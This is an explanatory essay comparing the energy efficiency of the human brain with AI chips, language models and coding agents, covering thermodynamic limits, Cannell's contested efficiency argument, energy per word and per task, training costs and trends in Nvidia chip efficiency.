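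Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is reasonable when measured against the Landauer limit, though on the low side. Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule is 900,000 to 9 million times below the ceiling calculated by Davidson and colleagues. This comparison crudely treats one synaptic operation as one 8-bit FLOP. The physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit, according to *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, notes published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His example was cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits.

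Cannell finds a much smaller gap because he compares the brain with the best possible conventional computer. He calculates the energy such a machine must use to keep its bits reliable, to move them and to multiply. Critics challenged him on all three points, many in a 2023 contest that offered a prize for checking his argument.

### Reliable bits

Heat can knock a switch into the wrong state. Cannell measures the energy needed to prevent this in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, the energy an electron gains moving through one volt. The Landauer limit is about 0.02 eV, but he says a switch using so little energy would be wrong half the time or take forever. At 0.1 eV, it would still be wrong about once in a hundred times. He takes 1 eV, more than 50 times the Landauer limit, as the energy a reliable bit needs.

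In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil (2023) objects that a bit can hold this energy without losing it, and that a machine can recover most of the energy when it erases the bit. The machine then has to give off only the Landauer minimum, however reliable the bit is. For his figure, Cannell had cited a paper by the computer scientist Michael Frank. DaemonicSigil notes that Frank's formula assumes the machine throws all the energy away, and that Frank discusses recovering part of it in the paper's next section.

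Cannell answered that every conventional computer does throw all of that energy away, and Ho and colleagues agree. Today's transistors discharge quickly and lose most of their stored energy as heat, and recovering it would require a substantial redesign. Ho and colleagues give a range of about 0.2 to 6 eV for the energy of a switch, which includes Cannell's 1 eV. So his figure is sound for conventional chips, though DaemonicSigil is right that physics doesn't require it.

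### Wires

Cannell's argument about wires held up less well. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies. Passing a bit from one tile to the next takes up to 1 eV. Moving a bit one millimetre therefore takes about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), or perhaps 10 at very low voltage with elaborate error correction. Real chip wires use between 10 and 100 femtojoules per bit over the same distance, and Cannell took the match as support for his model.

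DaemonicSigil replied that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, because moving it doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops the drive can recover the energy that set it moving.

Byrnes, whose estimates for modest hardware Cannell had criticised, rejected the picture of tiles in comments that appear in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the July 2023 post that announced the contest's results. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, he explained, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost at once. The parts of the wire never hold different bits, so no part has to replace its bit with its neighbour's, and the Landauer limit doesn't apply at each nanometre. Engineers can work out everything they need to know about a wire from its resistance, capacitance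 and inductance per unit length.

Another commenter, spxtr, offered an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable as a counterexample. Of 1 watt fed in at 5 gigahertz, 0.094 watts reach the other end and the rest becomes heat. The standard formula for channel capacity gives a maximum of 160 billion bits a second, so the cable would use about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure. That data rate is a theoretical limit, and a thick cable is very different from the tiny wires on a chip, but the example is still enough to disprove a proposed law of physics for all wires.

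Cannell's numbers match the energy that wires in real chips use now, but the reasons lie in engineering, and lower voltages could reduce the figure about 50-fold without any new physics. The usual formula for the energy in a charged wire, half the capacitance times the voltage squared, gives about 50 femtojoules per millimetre at today's 0.7 V. At 0.1 V, the lowest voltage that Ho and colleagues consider practical, it gives about 1 femtojoule per millimetre.

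Signals can also travel as light or through superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. Cannell rules out light as a replacement for the short wires on a chip because its wavelength is about 1,000 times that of the electrons, which makes the components too bulky. He calls superconductors even less practical. DaemonicSigil points out that some superconductors work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that Cannell is by this stage relying on an engineering judgement, which future inventors may not share, rather than on thermodynamics.

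### Multiplication in a synapse

Chips multiply with digits, while a synapse multiplies by varying the strength of the signal it passes on. That strength depends on how many charged particles flow through the synapse, and random variation in that number limits its precision. Cannell calculates that a synapse needs about 100,000 particles to be as precise as an 8-bit number. Each particle takes a little under 0.1 eV, so one multiplication takes at least 6,000 eV.

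The result depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits, because energy rises exponentially with precision. Cannell chose 8 partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn. Measurements in the hippocampus suggest about 5 bits per synapse. He accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the precise ones account for most of the total energy because each uses so much more.

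DaemonicSigil answered that a machine need not multiply this way. A digital machine that erased both 8-bit inputs at the Landauer limit would use only about 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times less. Cannell replied that this ignores the circuits and wiring of any multiplier people could build. Work by Ho and colleagues supports him on this point. Their central estimate for the best conventional chip comes to about 5,300 eV for 8-bit numbers, close to Cannell's figure for a synapse. The table gives these figures in joules, alongside the energy that brains and chips actually use.

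| One multiplication or synaptic operation | Energy (J) |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of Davidson and colleagues, 8-bit | 3 × 10^-20 |
| DaemonicSigil's ideal digital machine, 8-bit | 5 × 10^-20 |
| Best conventional chip, Ho and colleagues, converted to 8-bit | 9 × 10^-16 |
| Cannell's minimum for a synapse, 8-bit | 10^-15 |
| The brain, by Olin-Ammentorp's count | 3 × 10^-14 to 3 × 10^-13 |
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit | 7 × 10^-13 |

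By this count the brain uses 30 to 300 times Cannell's minimum. His own figures give a smaller gap, a factor of 5 to 50. He estimates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 W and its synapses about the same, for a total of 0.2 to 2 W, and he takes the brain's actual power as 10 W, half the usual figure. He describes the brain as within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for a computer of its size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires and could use less energy, but it would also have less surface to lose heat through.

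The table also suggests that conventional chips could become more energy efficient than the brain. If Ho and colleagues are right, the best chips would use between a thirtieth and a three-hundredth as much energy for an 8-bit arithmetic operation as the brain uses for a synaptic operation. But this comparison overstates the chips' advantage, because a synapse stores its own memory and the estimate for chips leaves out most memory.

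### A kilowatt for each artificial brain

Cannell applies the same reasoning to graphics processors. Each transistor in a 2021 model used a few hundred electrons to switch, though in theory one would be enough. That puts the processor about 100 times above the limit. Even a perfect chip would need energy for its wires, so he thinks the real gap is closer to 10 times.

This is less than the 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues found, partly because Cannell estimates how little energy a chip would need to do the same logic at the same speed, while Ho and colleagues also let designers remove some of the logic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve such operations, that is about ten times as many as a multiplier needs. A more specialised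 chip could avoid some of this overhead but could do fewer kinds of work.

Cannell also estimated how much power a brain-sized AI would need on 2021 hardware. A single graphics processor could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory it would need. About 1,000 processors together could hold the network and run 1,000 copies of it at once by batching. They would draw about a megawatt, or 1 kW per copy. By his count, that is 100 times the power of a brain but only 10 times that of a human body.

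The estimate assumes that somebody knows how to make such a network think, which nobody did when Cannell wrote. Although he is sceptical about further gains in conventional chips, he expects the power needed for each copy to fall 100-fold eventually, to about 10 W. He expects this to come from better software and neuromorphic hardware, which copies features of the brain such as memory placed beside computation. He doubts that the power would fall much below the brain's level. He also says that an artificial brain running 1,000 times faster would draw 1,000 times the power, so each thought would still take the same energy.

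### What Cannell conceded

Much of the argument was about which kinds of computer Cannell's claims were meant to cover. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell accused Yudkowsky of misunderstanding the Landauer limit. He took Yudkowsky to mean conventional computers, reasoning that it would be strange to compare the energy neurons use to pump ions with an exotic machine. But Yudkowsky had written about the thermodynamic limit, which is far lower than any limit for conventional chips.

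When DaemonicSigil's essay appeared, Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers. He said reversible ones could obviously be more efficient eventually, but it wasn't clear that anyone could make them practical, and almost nobody was trying. One reader complained that "near thermodynamic limits" sounds much stronger than "near the limits of conventional computers", and Cannell agreed that he should add the qualifier. Cannell's essay does mention it several times, and *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the post that launched the contest, defended him on this point.

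The contest drew over 100 comments. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the Epoch AI study, each won $150. The organiser, a self-described layman, judged entries by whether they brought new technical arguments, so the prizes don't show who was right. He had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but by the end of the contest he was much more sceptical and thought the model of wires as tiles was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in hardware design sensible.

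Without the tile argument, Cannell's case rests on how engineers build chips today. Conventional chips waste the energy in each bit, and fetching data from distant memory takes a lot of energy. These are good reasons to expect graphics processors to run into limits. But they provide little evidence about the limits of machines built differently, which are what matter for how efficient AI could ever become.

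### A forecast of two orders of magnitude

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated that computer hardware was about five orders of magnitude behind the brain in both cost and energy efficiency, and expected it to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years. They made this argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for a contest on the future of AI. Sanders, who worked at OpenAI at the time, has a doctorate in applied physics, for which he studied possible successors to the silicon transistor.

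Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's main physical argument is that the voltage of an ordinary transistor can't fall very far. At room temperature, changing the current through one tenfold takes at least 0.06 V, whatever its material or shape, and a useful switch needs a large difference in current between on and off. To get around this limit, engineers would have to run chips near absolute zero, manufacture them so precisely that they could work with smaller margins, or replace the transistor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that only precise manufacturing was plausible, and that it would not improve efficiency by many orders of magnitude. The replacements then in laboratories aimed at twofold gains, but closing the gap would take a 10,000-fold gain.

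They saw more hope in chip design. Better layouts in recent generations of Nvidia processors had raised the number of operations per transistor in each clock cycle by about 50% every three years. Another 15 years at that rate would give roughly a sevenfold gain, and they allowed for a 100-fold gain if the pace picked up.

The weak part of their essay is its estimate of how far hardware is from the brain's efficiency. They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least a million times Byrnes's figure. They treat each neuron as about 1,000 times more complex than an artificial one and assume that it computes about 100 times a second, whether or not it fires. At 20 watts, 10^21 FLOP/s would be 5 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, which is above the ceiling that Davidson and colleagues derived from the Landauer limit. Even the lower figure is only six times below that ceiling. Either the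 brain's operations are much simpler than a FLOP, or the estimate is too high. In both cases, hardware is closer to the brain's efficiency than they thought.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered it an open question how much computing an AI needs. They were almost certain that if AI able to do nearly all human work at human cost arrived by 2043, the reason would be that it needed far less computing than they attributed to the brain. Their forecast for chips doesn't depend on how much computing the brain does. A hundredfold gain in 15 years would use up most of the 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues expect conventional chips to have left.

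## The view that AI already rivals the brain on energy

Both views described so far assume that AI uses much more energy than a person for the same work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed this in February 2026, when an interviewer at an event in India asked him about AI's electricity use. As Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (2026), Altman thinks the fair comparison is between a trained model and an adult answering the same question. He said AI has "probably" caught up with humans on energy efficiency by that measure.

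In June 2025 Altman put the energy for an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, or about 1,200 joules. A brain uses that much in a minute and a body in 12 seconds. If he is right, ChatGPT uses less energy than a person's brain on any question that would take the person more than a minute, provided its answer is as good. But he didn't explain how OpenAI arrived at the figure, and it predates GPT-5 and later models. The result also depends on whether one compares energy per operation, per task or per learner.

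### Energy per operation

Byrnes and others have based their estimates of the brain's computing power on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020). Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the number.

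Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that starts from the brain's mechanisms. A cell can affect what a person does only through the signals it sends to other cells. Carlsmith reasons that a computer therefore needs to reproduce those signals and can ignore much of the chemistry inside the cell. Counting the pulses that cross synapses gives the range Byrnes started from, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this range probably covers learning too, partly because some learning processes are slow.

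Estimates of the brain's computation vary enormously with the level of detail modeled. Carlsmith cites a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who estimated 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of the brain's networks and 10^43 FLOP/s for one that tracks single molecules. Carlsmith's own range depends on his assumption that most of this detail doesn't matter.

Another method starts with the computation that software needs for a task and scales it up by the share of the brain that does the same task. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed would take about 10^10 FLOP/s. As a middle estimate, Carlsmith supposes that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, and that software would need 100 times as much computation to do it as well as a person. That gives 10^14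 FLOP/s for the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain comes to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up" and takes the result only as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low.

The Landauer limit gives a rough ceiling on the computing power needed to match the brain. With 20 W at body temperature, an ideal conventional computer could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, enough for about 10^21 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than this. The ceiling isn't strict, because the brain's operations may not erase information the way a FLOP does. Carlsmith only briefly discusses the remaining method, which starts from how fast the brain moves information.

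He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. Dividing his figures by 20 W gives the brain's efficiency in FLOP per joule. The table compares the results with a chip that performs 10^13 FLOP per joule, Davidson and colleagues' figure for early 2025. It also includes Olin-Ammentorp's count of synaptic operations and a much higher figure from *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025), which assumes that the brain performs 10^18 operations a second on 25 W.

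| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Operations per joule | The chip by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 20 times better |
| Olin-Ammentorp, low | 7 × 10^13 | 3.5 × 10^12 | 3 times better |
| Olin-Ammentorp, high | 7 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 3.5 times worse |
| Carlsmith, central | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 5 times worse |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 500 times worse |
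| Liang | 10^18 | 4 × 10^16 | 4,000 times worse |

The chip would need 100 W, the same as a human body, to perform 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure. But 10^13 FLOP per joule is a peak figure that chips reach only with low-precision numbers. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, about 1/36 of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The chips also use less than half of a data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

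The choice of brain estimate matters more than any of this, since the highest figure in the table is 80,000 times the lowest. Liang calculates that the graphics processors of 2012 were six to seven orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. With Carlsmith's central estimate, the gap would have been only three to four orders of magnitude.

Carlsmith's figures are also for the amount of computation he thinks would be enough, not the minimum needed. He compares the problem to asking how many bricks it takes to bridge a river when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks could do the same job as the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. If AI can do a person's work with less computation than the brain's mechanisms suggest, chips compare better with the brain than the table implies.

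### Memory and communication

A count of operations leaves out the work of storing and moving information. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its arithmetic units busy, so he warns that his figures don't show which real machines could match a brain. He mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a simulation of a brain and found that storing the strengths of all its synapses would take 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's wiring at every step.

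Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at 4.7 bits per synapse. The largest of the 170 AI systems in the survey can store 288 gigabytes, less than 1/200 of the low estimate.

Communication may be an even tighter constraint. Moving data between a computer's parts takes time and wiring, which can limit its speed more than arithmetic does. The problem grows with size, because the number of connections grows faster than the number of processors. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by "traversed edges per second" (TEPS), a measure of how fast a machine can follow the links in a large network. AI Impacts counted each pulse that crosses a synapse as one traversal, so it multiplied the brain's number of synapses by their average firing rate and got 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversals a second.

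The fastest computer on this measure in 2014, a supercomputer called Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13. Matching the brain would have taken between one and 28 Sequoias. Matching Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's arithmetic would take about ten V100 graphics processors, which sold for roughly $10,000 each in 2020. Although the dates are six years apart, the figures still suggest that the brain's communication is harder to match than its arithmetic.

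AI Impacts estimates that at least 10% of the brain's energy is used for communication, and suggests that the brain would be unlikely to have evolved to use so much on something unimportant. If a computer needed the usual mix of communication and arithmetic to match the brain, it would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 10 to 300 times Carlsmith's central figure. The method treats following one link as equivalent to one pulse crossing a synapse, and leaves out whatever happens inside each neuron.

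A machine doesn't have to match the brain's operations, memory or data traffic if it can do the same work another way, so comparing the work each completes is more useful than comparing their parts.

### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp compares people and language models by the words they produce. People in conversation speak a median of about 200 words a minute. A brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, or 6 joules per word at that rate. Most people speak between 100 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of 4 to 12 joules per word. The whole body, at 100 W, uses 30 joules per word at the median rate.

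Language models read and write tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Olin-Ammentorp took the energy per token of 12 models from ML.Energy, a public benchmark that measured them on recent Nvidia data-centre processors, and assumed two tokens per word, which is cautious because other writers use about 1.3. The models used clearly less energy per word than people, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

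Estimates for working chatbots also put their energy use per word below the brain's. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 0.3 watt-hours for a short ChatGPT exchange with a reply of about 400 words, which is 2.7 joules per word. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. If that reply is also 400 words long, it uses 5.4 joules per word, slightly less than the brain alone.

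The figure for people counts all of the brain's energy, including background activity it can't switch off. People also think without words. But Olin-Ammentorp cites evidence that people work at about ten bits a second in many tasks, including speech, video games and solving a Rubik's cube, so the comparison may hold beyond conversation.

Words are also an imperfect measure of work. A chatbot may write 400 words where a colleague would say 20, and the short answer may be better. Many newer models also write reasoning text that the user doesn't see. At the rate Couch cites, a model that wrote 5,000 hidden tokens before a 400-word reply would use about 28 joules for each word the user reads, nearly as much as a speaker's whole body uses per word. But people also think before they write. Someone who takes 20 minutes over a 400-word letter uses 60 joules of brain energy per word, or 300 joules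 counting the whole body. So a model probably uses less energy than a person for short pieces of writing that it does well.

### How batching makes this possible

The low energy per word depends on batching. A language model uses most or all of its parameters to produce each token. They don't fit in the small, fast memory beside the processor's arithmetic units, so the processor has to fetch them from its main memory each time. If 50 users are waiting, it can fetch each parameter once and use it for all 50.

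Olin-Ammentorp describes the result with a simple formula:

energy per token = (m × b + k) / b

Here b is the number of users in the batch, k is the energy needed to fetch the parameters once, and m is the energy each user's own calculations require. As b grows, each user's share of k shrinks, and the energy per token falls towards m.

Rough figures for an H100 show how strong the effect is. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 gigabytes. The processor can read 3,300 gigabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes 0.021 seconds and uses about 15 joules at its full 700 W. The arithmetic for one token, at two FLOP per parameter, uses only about 0.1 joules. At two tokens per word, this gives the following totals.

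| Users in the batch | Energy per word |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 J |
| 5 | 6 J |
| 20 | 1.7 J |
| 100 | 0.5 J |

With a single user, the processor would use five times as much energy per word as a speaking brain, and about as much as the whole body. With five users it matches the brain, and with 20 it is more than three times as efficient. The true saving from large batches is smaller, because the processor must also store and reread each user's conversation separately. Olin-Ammentorp notes that beyond a certain size, a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without saving more energy.

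A brain works for one person and answers quickly without any of this. An AI that has to serve one person just as quickly loses much of its energy advantage. A household robot can't wait for 20 other robots to need the same calculation, and a company that keeps its data on its own computers may have too few users at night.

By the same calculation, a smaller model with 10 billion parameters would use about 4 joules per word for a single user, less than a brain uses. That makes it more efficient than a person only if a model of that size can do the job.

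### A day's work

Short answers are an easy test for AI. Most paid work takes hours, and people can keep a project in mind throughout. In an eight-hour day, a person's body uses 0.8 kilowatt-hours, of which the brain uses 0.16. By 2026 developers were giving similar work to agents, programs in which a language model makes a plan, runs other software, reads the results and decides what to do next. An agent calls the model many times for each user request.

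In January 2026, Couch, who works in software, estimated how much energy he used running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which logs every token it processes. His median session had 24 calls to the model and 592,000 tokens. Anthropic doesn't publish its energy use, so he started with an Epoch AI estimate for very long queries to an older OpenAI model and used Anthropic's prices to divide the energy among different types of token. He estimated that the median session used 41 watt-hours, about 138 times as much as a typical chatbot query. On a median working day, he ran two or three agents at once for a few hours and used an estimated 1.3 kilowatt-hours.

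In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather published a similar calculation for eight weeks of his own work. He typed 1,138 requests, which led to more than 14,000 calls and 3.2 billion tokens. His best estimate was 170 kilowatt-hours in total, or 3.0 a day, with a range of 1.2 to 5.9. His median session used 0.6 kilowatt-hours, almost 15 times as much as Couch's. His sessions were longer, and some used several agents to analyse large sets of data.

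*AgentStop* (2026), a study of agents that run on consumer devices, measured the energy use of one built on a small coding model. The agent used an average of 3.0 watt-hours on each programming task it failed. Such tasks took up to ten minutes and 50 to 60 calls to the model.

| Work | Energy | Time a body takes to use it | Time a brain takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed task, small local agent | 3 Wh | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |
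| Couch's median session | 41 Wh | 25 minutes | 2 hours |
| Hausfather's median session | 600 Wh | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| Couch's median day | 1,300 Wh | 13 hours | 65 hours |
| Hausfather's average day | 3,000 Wh | 30 hours | 150 hours |

According to the table, Couch's median session used less energy than a person's body if it did work that would take a person more than 25 minutes. For Hausfather's, the threshold was six hours. A good session could exceed either threshold, but neither man measured how long the work would have taken him without AI.

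Both men also kept working while their agents ran. Couch and his agents used about 2.1 kilowatt-hours on a median day, counting eight hours of his metabolism. That is 2.6 times what he would have used alone, so he saved energy only if he got more than that many times as much done. Hausfather would have had to get almost five times as much done.

So Altman's claim is much less secure for long tasks than for short answers. Part of the reason is that a model has no lasting memory of the job, so an agent has to process its whole record of the work at each step. Hausfather found that 96% of his tokens came from this rereading and only 0.4% were text that the model wrote. A person doesn't have to go over all their earlier work before typing the next line. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured several agent designs on software tasks and three types of hardware, and found that more complex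 agents generally used more energy.

These estimates for large models are uncertain because Couch and Hausfather counted tokens and had to guess the energy per token. The largest unknown is the energy needed to reread a token already processed. Hausfather assumed this was 10% of the energy for a new token, based on Anthropic's prices, and tested values from 1% to 25%. Couch calls his estimate "napkin math", but one check supports it. He paid the equivalent of about $17.50 for usage that he estimated took 1.3 kilowatt-hours. If all of Anthropic's customers used as much energy per dollar, serving them would take about 85 megawatts, close to a separate estimate of more than 80 megawatts by Josh You of Epoch AI.

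The comparison would change again if it included human energy use beyond food. According to The Climate Brink, an electric car uses 3 kilowatt-hours to drive ten miles, so an average commute could use as much energy as Hausfather's agents did in a day.

### Raising a person and training a model

People use less energy to learn than models do. Olin-Ammentorp equates training a 10-billion-parameter model with 25 years of human life, which takes about 22 MWh at 100 W. Zador and colleagues estimate 50,000 MWh for a leading model, enough to power about 2,300 people for their first 25 years.

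Ostrovsky writes that training the final version of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That is about 17,000 MWh if it includes only household electricity, and roughly 300,000 MWh if it includes all the fuel and power that the American economy uses per person. The same energy would cover between about 800 and 14,000 human upbringings. Developing a model also takes energy beyond the final training run. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers that Epoch AI examined, final training runs took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development, and the rest went to experiments and models that the companies never released.

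A leading model learns more facts than any one person. It can answer questions about medicine, law and programming in dozens of languages, and only a large group of graduates could match that range. But it needs far more examples to learn from than a person does. The program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for 20 years would play only 73,000.

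Olin-Ammentorp attributes part of the difference to the brain's more selective and continual learning. A trained model can use new information only by keeping it in the text it is working on, which is one reason agents have to reread so much.

Dividing the training energy among a model's users reverses the comparison. Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. If a model that took 50,000 MWh to train served that many people, each user's share would be 50 watt-hours, or half an hour of a body's energy use. Even using the high estimate for Grok 4 and adding four times that amount for research, the share would be 1.5 kilowatt-hours, or 15 hours of a body's energy use. By contrast, a person who has trained for 25 years can advise only a few people at a time.

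This argument works only for widely used models. A company that trained a leading model for 100 specialists would use 500 MWh per specialist, as much energy as 23 upbringings. Developers also replace their models often, while a doctor may work for 40 years after qualifying.

### Whether evolution counts as training

In the same interview, Altman argued more broadly that it takes about 20 years of life, and all the food a person eats in that time, "before you get smart". He also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who had to learn to escape predators and eventually to do science. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reported that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the comparison.

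Counting evolution makes the comparison far more favorable to AI. If those 100 billion people lived an average of 30 years at 100 W, they used about 2.6 × 10^12 MWh, some 50 million times as much as Zador and colleagues estimate for training a leading model. Some writers, including Jesse Hoogland, also count the computing done by animals' nervous systems over millions of years. They conclude that evolution was many orders of magnitude less efficient than AI training methods.

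Byrnes thinks this compares the wrong things. In his view, training a model corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning, and the genome corresponds to the code a developer writes before training starts. The genome is far too small to list the strengths of 100 trillion synapses, so a child has to learn most of what an adult knows. Byrnes suggests multiplying Carlsmith's estimates by a billion seconds, or about 31 years. The central estimate then gives 10^24 FLOP, the lifetime total that Davidson and colleagues used.

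His comparison seems the better one for a question about energy. Nobody has to repeat evolution to raise another child, just as nobody has to reinvent neural networks to train another model. If evolution counts on the human side, the history behind AI should count too, including the failed experiments and the lives of the researchers who ran them. So should evolution itself, because people wrote most of the text that language models learn from. The same 100 billion ancestors then count on both sides and cancel out.

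The evolution argument is relevant to a different question, which is how much energy it takes to discover an efficient learning method. Engineers might use an enormous amount if they had to search blindly, as evolution did. But they can study the brain and build on each other's results, so evolution's energy use is probably a poor guide to theirs.

### What the disagreement turns on

People who accept all of these comparisons can still disagree about how much more efficient AI will become. AI that uses less energy than a person to write a letter might improve another thousandfold or hardly at all. Much depends on how fast conventional chips improve and when they stop improving. Olin-Ammentorp expects that within about a decade a multiplication on a chip could use no more energy than a synaptic operation, while Ho and colleagues expect chips to reach a limit after roughly a 200-fold gain in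 efficiency.

Software could matter more than chips, since Davidson and colleagues expect most of the possible savings to come from better ways to learn. Agents that didn't have to reread their work would also need less energy, even on today's chips. If progress in both chips and software slows, further gains would depend on whether hardware built on other principles can be made to work outside the laboratory. These forecasts all assume a pace of research that would change if AI began to do much of the research itself.

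## How fast AI chips are becoming more energy efficient

Leading AI chips perform about 30% to 40% more operations per joule each year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a rate of roughly 40%, as does Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). But the 2026 guide also gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years, which implies growth of only 29% a year. At 40%, efficiency would double in about two years. The guide's example is closer to the slower rate. Nvidia's B200 chip, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per joule as the company's A100 from 2020, a gain of 32% a year.

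These rates are based on Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 AI chips that takes most of its figures from the makers' datasheets. Neither rate has a margin of error. An earlier Epoch AI study compared chips only in 32-bit number format and found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years, or rose about 26% a year. Its margin of error for the doubling time was 2.7 to 3.3 years.

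Computers' energy efficiency used to improve faster. In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues reported that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, growth of roughly 55% a year that became known as Koomey's law. Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, close to the slower of Epoch AI's two rates for AI chips.

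The energy efficiency of the leading supercomputers has hardly improved in the past two years. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by how many floating-point operations (FLOP) they perform per joule on a standard benchmark. The third-place score was 69.1 billion FLOP per joule in November 2024 (TOP500, 2024) and 69.4 billion in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026). Growth of 40% a year would have raised it to about 118 billion. The leader in June 2026, KAIROS in Toulouse, reached 73.3 billion. The ten most efficient machines were still the same in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

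The Green500 is a poor guide to AI chips, though. Its benchmark uses 64-bit arithmetic, which AI rarely needs, and its top three systems all use Nvidia chips from the H100's 2022 generation. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies have made memory and other components hard for anyone else to buy. The list has therefore stalled partly because newer chips are going into AI data centres.

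### Five generations of Nvidia processors

A chip's FLOP per joule depends heavily on how many bits it uses for each number, since shorter numbers take less energy to process. Nvidia publishes each chip's top speed at several lengths, and dividing that speed by the chip's rated power gives its efficiency. For example, SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9 × 10^15 4-bit operations a second. Nvidia rates the chip at 1,000 W, so it can perform up to 9 × 10^12 of these operations per joule.

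The table gives the results for five generations. It leaves out the doubled speeds that Nvidia also advertises, which apply only when half of a model's parameters are zero.

| Processor | Rated power | FLOP per joule at 16 bits | FLOP per joule at the shortest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 300 W | 7 × 10^10 | 7 × 10^10 (16-bit) |
| V100 (2017) | 300 W | 4.2 × 10^11 | 4.2 × 10^11 (16-bit) |
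| A100 (2020) | 400 W | 7.8 × 10^11 | 7.8 × 10^11 (16-bit) |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.8 × 10^12 (8-bit) |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 2.3 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^12 (4-bit) |

From the A100 to the B200, energy efficiency at each chip's shortest number format rose almost 12-fold, or 84% a year. At a constant 16 bits, it rose 2.9-fold, or 30% a year. The remaining factor of four comes from shortening each number from 16 bits to 4. At 4 bits, the B200's efficiency is close to the 10^13 FLOP per joule that Davidson and colleagues assumed for chips in early 2025.

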